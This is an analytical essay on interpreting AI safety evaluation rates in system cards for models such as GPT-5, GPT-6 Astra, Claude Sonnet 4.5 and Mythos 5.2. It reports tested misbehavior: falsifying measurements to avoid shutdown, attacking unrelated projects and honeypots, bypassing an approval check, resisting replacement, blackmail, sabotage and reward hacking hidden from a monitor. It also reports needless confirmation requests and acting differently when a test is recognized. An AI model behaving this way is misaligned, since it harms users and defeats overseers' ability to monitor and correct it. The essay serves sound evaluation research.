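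The wording of the instructions can have an even larger effect. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked unrelated open-source projects, for example by contributing malicious code under an invented identity. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether Astra could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

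The 0.4% rate shows that Astra usually obeys a clear limit, and the 12% rate shows what can happen if a user forgets to state one. If a developer published only the lower rate, the result would cover only customers who write careful instructions.

The rate can also depend on how strongly the model's goal is stated. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from Apollo Research, describes a test in which the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor. Honest readings could lead regulators to shut the organization down. In one run, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator and made up a temperature for it. When told "Your goal is X", GPT-5 falsified the measurements in 3.4% of runs. When told that X was its only goal and nothing else mattered, it did so in 21%.

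The same change barely affected o3, whose rate went from roughly 0% to 1%. On this test, GPT-5 was worse than its predecessor by about 3 percentage points with the weak wording and 20 with the strong wording. But across all 24 of Apollo's test environments, GPT-5 acted deceptively about half as often as o3 (2.46% against 5.12%). An average over many environments reflects the general tendency better than any single test, but it can hide a serious regression in one of them.

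### Attempts, time and effort

Some tests give the model one chance to misbehave and others give it many. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, measured how often Astra and Sol obeyed malicious instructions hidden in content such as web pages. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the chance of at least one successful attack was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a reduction of 69%.

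If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rates at 15 attempts imply success rates of about 0.59% per attempt for Astra and 2.08% for Sol, a reduction of 72%. At 100 attempts, the formula gives 45% and 88%, a reduction of 49%. With enough attempts, both models fail almost every scenario and the reduction approaches zero.

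These figures are only illustrative, because some scenarios will be much easier to attack than others, which makes the attempts unlikely to be fully independent. But no probability can exceed 100%, so the gap has to close eventually as attempts increase. The reduction per attempt is what matters for a user who meets one malicious web page. An attacker who can try all day faces something closer to the reduction over 100 attempts. The comparison may also be mismatched, because OpenAI says the Astra version had its safeguards enabled but does not say this about Sol.

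Longer work also creates more opportunities for misbehavior. OpenAI sells always-on agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra. It tested whether they keep to the limits of each task when several tasks follow one another. With the same model and rules, the grader found moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten.

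Time limits made less difference. When OpenAI gave Astra a clock and simulated deadlines from four minutes to one year, its failure rate on the Broken Search Tool test was between 2.5% and 3.3%, up from 1.6% at the maximum reasoning budget. The rate roughly doubled, but it was still so far below Sol's 77.8% that the reduction relative to Sol only fell from 98% to about 96%.

Another setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it responds. OpenAI reports most of its alignment comparisons at the maximum effort for both models, so it can't pick the setting that makes each one look best. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra, however, gives the highest capability score at any effort. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also point out that the Astra system card does not always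 properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. If a developer similarly reported the lowest misbehavior rate at any effort, each extra setting it tried would give the new model another chance at a low rate.

### What counts as misbehavior

After GPT-5's release, Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception for its impossible coding task. GPT-5's deception rate on the task fell from 57% to 2.1%, although the model had not changed.

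This decision also had a large effect on the overall result. If Apollo gives its 24 environments equal weight, a 55-point fall in one of them lowers the average by about 2.3 points. GPT-5's overall rate under the new definition is 2.46%, so the old definition would have nearly doubled it. Apollo describes the revised overall figures as slightly lower than those in the system card, which is reasonable in percentage points but not in relative terms.

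The definition of a violation can also affect how serious a rate sounds. OpenAI tested what models do after Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands, has blocked an action. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs. In nearly all of these, it retried a similar command, which the rejection message had told it not to do. It exploited a gap in the system to bypass the check in 0.3% of runs. Both are violations, but a company deciding whether to give Sol access to its servers would presumably care much more about the 0.3%.

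In another test, OpenAI gave the models a browsing task and a simulated message board on which other agents seemed to urge improper actions, such as disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. The reduction is 68% if engaging counts as misbehavior and 100% if only following the instructions does.

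OpenAI also tested whether models would attack a honeypot, a tempting target planted outside their assigned task, while they worked on extremely hard hacking exercises. At least four figures for Sol appear to come from this same test. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol exceeded its authorized scope in 48% of cases. The system card gives 55.4% for substantial attacks. Its appendix, which uses a slightly updated version of the test, gives 59.6% for attempts and 53.0% for successes.

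Astra made no attacks in any of these versions, so the relative reduction is always 100%. It would be 100% whether the predecessor's rate was 60% or 0.6%, which makes the result look more stable than it is. OpenAI also cautions that zero attacks on two planted services doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

### Errors by the grader

Even with a clear definition, the grader will misclassify some runs. Let *p* be the true misbehavior rate, *s* the share of misbehaving runs that the grader catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of good runs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate *q* is:

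*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the grader catches every case of misbehavior but also flags 2% of good runs, and the new model truly misbehaves half as often as the old one. The measured reduction then depends heavily on the starting rate:

| True rates, old and new | Measured rates | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 41.2% and 21.6% | 48% |
| 10% and 5% | 11.8% and 6.9% | 42% |
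| 2% and 1% | 3.96% and 2.98% | 25% |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 2.20% and 2.10% | 4% |

False positives barely affect the high rates. In the last row, more than nine in ten flags are false, so halving the true rate barely changes the measured rate. A model that never misbehaved would still get a rate of 2%. A grader that is accurate enough for a stress test can therefore be useless for measuring rare misbehavior.

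If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, we can recover the true ratio from the measured rates:

*p*₁/*p*₀ = (*q*₁ − *f*) / (*q*₀ − *f*)

The share of misbehavior that the grader misses cancels out of the percentage reduction between models, but the false-positive rate, *f*, doesn't, which matters for GPT-5's deception rate on ordinary conversations. When OpenAI checked its monitor on an internal set of conversations, 81% of the ones it flagged were really deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. These figures don't give *f* on ordinary traffic, because the 81% depends on how common deception was in the internal set. But *f* can't be much above 2.1%, since the monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses. The reduction from o3 was the published 56% if *f* was close to zero, and 71% if *f* was 1%.

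False positives that affect both models equally make an improvement look smaller than it is, so a developer with an imperfect grader could fairly argue that its published reduction understates the real one.

A grader that wrongly flags one model's good runs more often than the other's can distort the comparison, especially when misbehavior is rare. Suppose both models truly misbehave in 1% of runs, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of the old model's good runs and 1% of the new model's. The measured rates are 2.98% and 1.99%, a false reduction of 33%. If both models misbehaved in 40% of runs, the same grading errors would produce a false reduction of only about 1.5%.

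Some evidence suggests that graders treat successive models differently. OpenAI tested how well a monitor that sees only a model's written reasoning can detect reward hacking on impossible coding tasks. Astra often described its workarounds as normal ways of organizing code, while Sol more openly described them as bypassing a constraint. Sol's honest runs also triggered false alarms, because its reasoning included temporary hacks that it later reversed. Both differences would make Astra look better than Sol even if the two misbehaved equally often. OpenAI could detect the problem because it had a separate grader to check the monitor against. Switching between a classifier and hidden tests can also considerably change the measured reduction in misbehavior, as the Claude 4 results showed.

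When rates are low, a good way to correct grader errors is to have people read the flagged runs. The grader flagged one of Astra's runs with a four-hour deadline as an attempt to get around Auto-review and another as an attack on the honeypot. OpenAI reviewed both by hand and judged them false positives. Such a review takes much longer when there are thousands of flags. As with Google's flagged responses, the comparison is fair only if the previous model's flagged runs are reviewed too.

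### What a shared test can cancel

Developers can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they build stress tests to provoke failures. Rates higher than in ordinary use are therefore not a flaw in the tests, just as car crash tests are useful even though most drives don't end in a crash.

Comparisons also need far fewer runs when rates are high. With the confidence interval for a ratio described earlier, it takes about 32 runs per model to detect a fall from 50% to 25%, and about 12,000 to detect a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%.

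Running both models on the same test also cancels some errors. If the grader misses a third of each model's misbehavior, both rates fall by a third and the relative reduction stays the same, just as it does when harder prompts multiply both rates equally. If both models have the same false positive rate, the false positives mostly cancel in the absolute reduction instead. In the 2% example above, the measured difference is always 98% of the true one, even where the relative reduction is badly wrong. This is a good reason to publish both reductions.

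In OpenAI's biology tests, the percentage reduction from Sol to Astra was nearly the same on two sets of prompts, even though Sol's rate was about 16 times as high on the first set. On prompts that attacking models had written to get around the refusals of earlier GPT models, Sol failed to refuse 89.7% of the most severe biological requests and Astra 1.8%, a reduction of 98%. On a separate set of severe biology prompts from sources including production data and human testers, Sol gave unsafe responses to 5.7% and Astra to 0.2%, a reduction of 96%.

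The cybersecurity tests show that an improvement on a stress test doesn't guarantee an improvement in ordinary use. In the stress test, which used prompts from attacking models, Sol failed to refuse 41.0% of cyber requests and Astra 8.5%, a reduction of 79%. But on conversations from real use, Astra's average safety score was slightly lower than Sol's, 0.970 compared with 0.983 on a scale where 1 is entirely safe.

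Giving both models the same test doesn't cancel out factors that affect one model more than the other, such as training on similar scenarios, an instruction that only one model follows, or a grader that detects one model's way of misbehaving. A setting with the same name can also affect the models differently. At medium reasoning effort, for example, Astra reasons much more briefly than Sol.

Two models' rates on the same test also can't be compared directly if the developer changes the test between models. When OpenAI updated its Auto-review test in September 2026, Sol's rate rose from 5% to 7.3%. OpenAI updated its Broken Search Tool test at the same time. It had first reported that Sol failed that test 10 times as often as Astra, but the later rates, 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, differ by a factor of 49. OpenAI was right to rerun Astra on the updated tests. Without the rerun, a reader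 comparing the next model's score with Astra's original one could not have told whether a difference came from the model or the test.

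## When the newer model recognizes the test

Two models' rates on the same test may not be comparable, because one model may recognize the test more often than the other, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Sometimes a model states it, for example by writing in its reasoning that a scenario looks staged, and sometimes it doesn't. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic notes that car crash tests don't have this complication, because a car crumples the same way whether or not the crash is a test.

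### How recognition changes a rate

If a model misbehaves at one rate when it recognizes a test and at another when it doesn't, the test measures a mixture of the two:

Measured rate = share recognized × rate when recognized + share unrecognized × rate when unrecognized

Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognizes and 10% of those it doesn't, and recognizes 20% of them. Its measured rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. The table compares it with three imaginary successors:

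| Model | Share recognized | Rate when recognized | Rate when unrecognized | Measured rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 2% | 10% | 8.4% | |
| More aware, same behavior | 80% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 57% |
| Equally aware, better behavior | 20% | 2% | 4% | 3.6% | 57% |
| More aware, worse behavior | 80% | 2% | 15% | 4.6% | 45% |

The model that behaves the same as the old one but recognizes tests more often shows a 57% reduction in measured misbehavior, even though it would misbehave as often as the old model whenever it took a situation to be real. A model that really did improve gets the same score. The model in the last row is 50% more likely than the old one to misbehave when it doesn't recognize a test, but its measured rate is still 45% lower.

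The false reduction is large only if the new model recognizes many more tests and misbehaves much less when it does. If both models misbehaved in 8% of recognized tests instead of 2%, the same increase in recognition would lower the measured rate only from 9.6% to 8.4%.

We can also calculate the largest reduction that awareness alone could produce. This happens when recognition eliminates misbehavior entirely, which leaves only the unrecognized tests. If *a*₀ is the share that the old model recognizes and *a*₁ the share that the new one does, then:

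Largest false reduction = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)/(1 − *a*₀)

With shares of 20% and 80%, the limit is 75%.

The limit assumes that recognizing a test never makes a model behave worse, which may not be true of some older models. Anthropic suggests that earlier models may have recognized some scenarios as fiction and "played along". If so, their measured misbehavior rates would be too high, and a newer model that objected to the scenarios instead would seem to have improved more than it had.

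### Stated awareness

In one test of Sonnet 4.5, a simulated user kept switching political opinions to see whether the model would agree with each of them, and the model replied that it thought the user was testing it. Sonnet 4.5 refused or made a remark like this in about 13% of its conversations with Anthropic's automated auditor, a model that invents and runs test scenarios. In separate scenarios, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1.

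The institute also found that Sonnet 4.5 acted to avoid being replaced 47% less often than Sonnet 4 (a factor of 1.9). Stated awareness can't account for most of this reduction. If the 16.6% and 3.5% figures apply to the same scenarios, it could produce a reduction of at most about 14%. For awareness to explain the whole improvement, Sonnet 4.5 would have had to recognize about half of the scenarios as tests, most of them without stating it.

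That is possible because what a model writes about a test is a poor guide to whether it recognizes one. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing unprompted almost five times as often as Sonnet 4, but when the institute asked it directly to classify situations as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the institute's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluations less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at identifying them when asked. The direct questions therefore don't support inferring from the unprompted remarks that awareness rose in Sonnet 4.5 or fell in Opus 4.6.

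The count can also rise because a model's style changes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6 did in the automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more frequent and differently phrased refusals, and less to any change in how the model reasons about tests.

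### Awareness and deception in GPT-5

Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception and had another model check the reasoning for two kinds of awareness. In 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how the task would be graded and what behavior would earn a reward. In 14%, it recognized that the task was a test of its alignment, meaning its honesty or ethics.

At first, awareness seemed to improve GPT-5's behavior. Alignment awareness appeared in 14.4% of all samples but only 7.2% of the deceptive ones, so GPT-5 deceived a little less than half as often in the aware samples as in the rest. Apollo had reported a similar pattern in OpenAI's system card and interpreted it as a sign that GPT-5 behaved well because it recognized the test.

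Apollo withdrew this interpretation after examining each test environment separately. In most of them, samples that showed awareness of the test were no more honest than those that didn't. The overall pattern came from differences between environments. An environment that looks like a test and offers little temptation contributes many aware, honest samples, while one that looks ordinary and offers more temptation contributes unaware, deceptive ones. Pooling them makes awareness appear to reduce deception even if it has no effect. In one environment, GPT-5 was more likely to break a rule covertly when it recognized the test. Apollo observed that the model tended to reason much more deeply about the ethical conflict in the samples where it broke the rule.

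Even if the pooled pattern were entirely causal, alignment awareness would have lowered GPT-5's overall deception rate by only about 8%, far less than the drop from o3 to GPT-5 or the effect of a more strongly worded goal. But this calculation covers only the awareness that GPT-5 wrote down, and Apollo could not rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in use.

### Suppressing recognition

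Correlations can't show whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, so Apollo proposed adding or removing that awareness directly. Anthropic tried to remove it from Sonnet 4.5. Models represent concepts as patterns of internal activity. Researchers can look for a pattern associated with testing by comparing a model's activity when it reads a sentence about an assistant being tested with its activity when it reads one about an ordinary conversation. They can then weaken that pattern while the model works and see whether it misbehaves more.

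Anthropic did this with several such patterns on tests that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files before a compliance check:

| Test | Stated awareness, normal | Misbehavior, normal | Misbehavior, awareness suppressed | Misbehavior, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
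| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not stated |

On the invented temptations, most patterns produced either no misbehavior or misbehavior rates of 1% to 5%, and the most effective one produced 8% to 9%. As a control, Anthropic disturbed ten randomly chosen patterns with the same force. The model's stated awareness of being tested fell by less and it never misbehaved, so a strong disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

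How much Sonnet 4.5 improves on Sonnet 4 depends heavily on which pattern is suppressed. On the invented temptations, Sonnet 4.5's misbehavior rate is normally 100% lower than Sonnet 4's. Suppressing the most effective pattern shrinks that reduction to about 18% to 27%, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 prompts. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4.5's rate rises to a few percent but stays far below Sonnet 4's. Awareness of being tested could therefore explain much of the improvement on the invented temptations but very little of it on research sabotage.

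The 18% to 27% probably understates the real improvement. It uses the worst result from several patterns, which tends to be high partly by chance. It also compares Sonnet 4.5 with suppression to Sonnet 4 without it. If Sonnet 4 recognized some of the same tests and behaved better as a result, suppression would have raised its rate too, widening the gap between the models.

Suppression may also have side effects. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the files and explained why. With awareness suppressed, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without reasoning about it. Anthropic says this is unusual when models misbehave naturally in such scenarios. The company suggests the suppression might have made the model take every available action, or slightly damaged its reasoning. The suppressed patterns might also represent ethical behavior as well as recognition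 of tests, though Anthropic considers this less likely because the sentences it compared don't mention good or bad conduct.

Still, this scenario is some evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was aware of the test without saying so. Its normal response didn't mention a test, but weakening a pattern associated with tests changed its behavior.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6 with four patterns, using unrelated patterns (such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving) as controls. In the automated audits, suppressing one of the four moderately increased misbehavior, mainly compliance with harmful requests from users and harmful instructions from the businesses deploying the model. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects. With that one pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did normally, although the system card describes the two models' normal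 rates as comparable. As with Sonnet 4, Anthropic did not measure the predecessor's rate under suppression in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is the worse model.

On tests of blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy and deceiving users, Opus 4.6's misbehavior stayed near zero whichever pattern Anthropic suppressed. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because suppression may have mostly stopped Opus 4.6 from mentioning the test. On the blackmail test, suppression nearly eliminated stated awareness of being tested, but when Anthropic used a second model to interpret Opus 4.6's internal activity, it still found unstated awareness fairly often.

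It is also unclear what the increase in compliance with harmful requests implies for real use. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may comply more often in realistic conditions than the company's tests indicate. Or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Mowshowitz thought it should not be very hard to find out which is true.

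### The models of November 2026

Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both showed more awareness of being tested than their predecessors. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's behavior in real settings is harder to predict because the model often suspects it is being tested.

In the weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 3.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. For awareness to explain the whole drop, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognize at least 85% of the scenarios if Mythos 5.1 recognized none, or at least 93% if Mythos 5.1 recognized half. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but shares this high are possible, since Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test on every research sabotage prompt. The small gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 may be due to chance, but a difference of about six percentage points in the share recognized could also produce it.

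GPT-6.2 Astra's greater awareness of being tested is harder to interpret because its scores on most alignment tests were similar to GPT-6 Astra's, according to the overview that thezvi quotes. If awareness lowers misbehavior, equal scores imply that the new model behaves worse when it doesn't recognize a test. For example, if recognition eliminated misbehavior and the share of tests recognized rose from 50% to 70%, the misbehavior rate on unrecognized tests would have to rise by two-thirds for the overall rate to stay the same.

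Mowshowitz reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, partly because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but that depends on how much awareness of being tested improves GPT-6.2 Astra's behavior, which the overview doesn't cover. When Apollo tested GPT-5, it found no consistent effect to correct for.

### Why developers still trust their results

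Anthropic treated Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested as an urgent reason to make its tests more realistic, but still concluded that the model was generally very safe. Its main argument was that the model behaved similarly in training, in tests and in early use by staff and outside partners. If Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well only when tested, its behavior should have differed when people used it for ordinary work. Anthropic also pointed out that the scenarios the model questioned would have looked suspicious to a person, and that the model consistently did not question many subtler ones, which covered essentially all the risks Anthropic was studying.

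The suppression results support this to some extent, because even suppressing the most effective pattern didn't raise Sonnet 4.5's rate above Sonnet 4's. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that awareness explains part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models. Anthropic also suspects that the mechanism is fairly innocent, and that recognizing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. A benign cause would not make the measured rate more accurate, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that the influence would still be a problem.

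Critics answer that much of this evidence depends on models' remarks about being tested. Mowshowitz expects these remarks to peak and then decline, as models become able to recognize a test without reasoning about it in words. A model that makes no remark about a subtle scenario might then have recognized it instantly. Early use is better evidence, but a few weeks of ordinary programming contain few chances to blackmail someone or cover up a crime, so a pilot could easily miss behavior that appears only in such situations.

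Test awareness has also hindered outside testers. According to thezvi, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo would have needed more time to reach one. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said it was becoming harder to distinguish an aligned model from one responding to the test. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, thought the alarm was excessive. He argued that test scenarios share recognizable language and components, so it is unsurprising that models identify them and act differently in artificial settings. His explanation is plausible and suggests writing less recognizable tests, but it doesn't help readers interpret the rates from existing ones.

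For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again relies on evidence from outside its behavioral tests, including monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and interpretability research. In thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned behavior is low. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

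### What a card would have to report

To keep two models' rates comparable, a card would have to report how often each model recognized the test, using the same grader and scenarios for both. It would also have to report each model's misbehavior rate separately for runs with and without signs of awareness. In the imaginary example, this would show that the 57% reduction is false, because both models would misbehave in 10% of the tests they didn't recognize. Apollo's correction shows that the card should make this comparison within each scenario before averaging. Otherwise, readers could mistake differences between scenarios for effects of awareness.

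Since stated awareness misses so many cases, the card would need a second measure, such as how well each model distinguishes tests from real use when asked. If the developer also suppresses awareness, it should do so in both models, with random controls for each. Anthropic had already run a similar experiment on Opus 4.5, so it wouldn't have needed a new method for Opus 4.6.

Making tests more realistic can distort the comparison with the previous model. Anthropic's auditor filters out some implausible scenarios, and without the filter, Sonnet 4.5's awareness scores were about 25% higher. A developer that adds such a filter, or switches to tests built from real conversations, has to rerun the previous model, as OpenAI did when it updated its tests.

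When a model recognizes nearly every run as a test, too few unrecognized runs remain for a useful comparison. Anthropic had this problem in October 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which often identified the tests in a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company explains that the set consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios, so it expected that the model recognized them all as tests, even when the model didn't say so. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results. The omission left a gap in the comparison with earlier models, but if the results had been published, readers could easily have mistaken a very low rate for better behavior.

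## From a test rate to harm in use

The harm a model does in use depends not only on its misbehavior rate but also on how many chances it gets to misbehave, how much damage each failure causes, and how many failures safeguards stop in time:

Expected harm = rate in use × number of opportunities × harm per failure × (1 − share that safeguards catch)

Safeguards include automated monitors, filters that block a response, and people who check the work. A relative reduction in a system card reflects only a change in how often the model misbehaves, usually in tests.

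Suppose a company gives a model a million coding tasks a year. The model damages something in 1% of them, each failure costs $100 to repair, and safeguards catch 80% of failures before they cost anything. The company then switches to a model with half the misbehavior rate. The table shows what can happen next:

| Situation | Rate | Tasks | Cost per failure | Share caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
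| Old model | 1% | 1 million | $100 | 80% | $200,000 |
| New model, nothing else changes | 0.5% | 1 million | $100 | 80% | $100,000 |
| New model, more tasks | 0.5% | 3 million | $100 | 80% | $300,000 |
| New model, wider permissions | 0.5% | 1 million | $300 | 80% | $300,000 |
| New model, less checking | 0.5% | 1 million | $100 | 40% | $300,000 |

The improvement itself could plausibly cause the last three situations. People use a better model more often and trust it with more important systems. If they have read that it misbehaves half as often, they may also check its work less carefully. The factors can also change in ways that reduce harm, for example when a developer adds a monitor at release.

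### GPT-5 in real conversations

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses in ordinary conversations as deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's. If GPT-5 produced about 2.3 times as many responses as o3, the number of flagged responses would be the same.

That growth doesn't affect a person who asks as many questions as before and now gets fewer than half as many deceptive answers. It matters more to a regulator or developer concerned with the total number of deceptive answers, though some of the extra use may come from people who would otherwise have used a worse model.

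The flagged responses range from relatively minor to more concerning, so counting them doesn't measure how much harm they did. When OpenAI sorted the responses by type, GPT-5 had a lower rate than o3 for every type except deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. In many of these cases, GPT-5 had no relevant source to cite.

For sycophancy, OpenAI published both a test result and a measurement from real use. The test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its successor, the faster version of GPT-5, scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. The score reflects how sycophantic the responses are, which isn't necessarily the share that are sycophantic. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model could be less sycophantic on the test than elsewhere.

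Results from real use suggest that this was not a serious problem. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paid users. This is a strong comparison because A/B tests give similar users different models over the same period. But OpenAI calls the measurement preliminary and gives only the reductions, so readers can't work out how many sycophantic responses remained.

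### Estimating a rate before release

An A/B test needs real users, so it comes too late to warn a developer before anyone uses the model. OpenAI has developed an earlier check called deployment simulation, which works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, discarding the old model's reply.
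3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use automated graders to find the share of replies that contain each kind of misbehavior. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

The simulation also makes tests harder to recognize. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. The model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all runs of traditional tests.

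OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes forecasts made this way from conversations with GPT-5.2. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. That leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. OpenAI expected the real violation rate to be lower, because the estimate left out safeguards other than the model's own training.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports 634 harassment violations per million replies in a sample of about 700,000 conversations from March 2026, which was higher than the original forecast. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, had improved the simulation and revised the forecast to 365, which was even further from the observed rate. They made the revision after the release but before they looked at the results.

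They made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior. These five show how much the accuracy varied, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
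| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. The worst forecast, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, which means using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast implied an 85% reduction from GPT-5.2, but the real rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

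Such large errors were unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. This difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, they estimate, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

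A much simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. This supports comparing a model with its predecessor, since the predecessor's rate in real use is often a good guide to the new model's. The simple forecast can't predict a change, though, and the simulation was better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

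### Whether hard prompts predict changes in use

Williams and colleagues also tested an inference that readers of system cards often make: that if a new model fails less often on hard prompts, it will misbehave less in use. They compared four successive GPT-5 models on the hard prompts from OpenAI's system cards and in real conversations. These are some of the results:

| Models and category | Failures on hard prompts | Change | Violations per 100,000 real replies | Change |
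|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 to 17.8 | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 to 56.0 | −20% |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 to 88.7 | +67% |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | −100% | 13.2 to 11.4 | −14% |

The sexual content result is the most troubling. Violations fell by 41% on the hard prompts but rose by 67% in real conversations. With about 200,000 conversations sampled per model, the rise is too large to be chance. The simulation was also wrong here.

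In 27 such comparisons, the hard prompts correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall 16 times, and the simulation did so 20 times. In the 13 where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts were right 7 times and the simulation 12 times. Of these 13, the hard prompts missed three because they concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three, the hard prompts were right 7 times out of 10, which is still a weak basis for a claim about use.

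For the typical behavior, the rate in real use varied more from week to week within one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changes its products' instructions during a deployment, and people use the products differently at different times, so even a comparison of real rates partly depends on which weeks are chosen. The samples also exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software, where rates may differ.

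Outside researchers usually can't run this check because they lack recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. That makes it useful as a rough independent check, but too imprecise to confirm a modest reduction.

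### A simulation of Astra's work inside OpenAI

Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chat, because an agent edits files, runs programs and contacts other systems. Letting an unreleased model do these things on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools' responses and gave that model access to a reconstruction of the original files.

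OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding tool. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete the final turn. A monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 means the action was part of a broader misaligned plan.

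| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% |
| 3 or higher | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | 53% |
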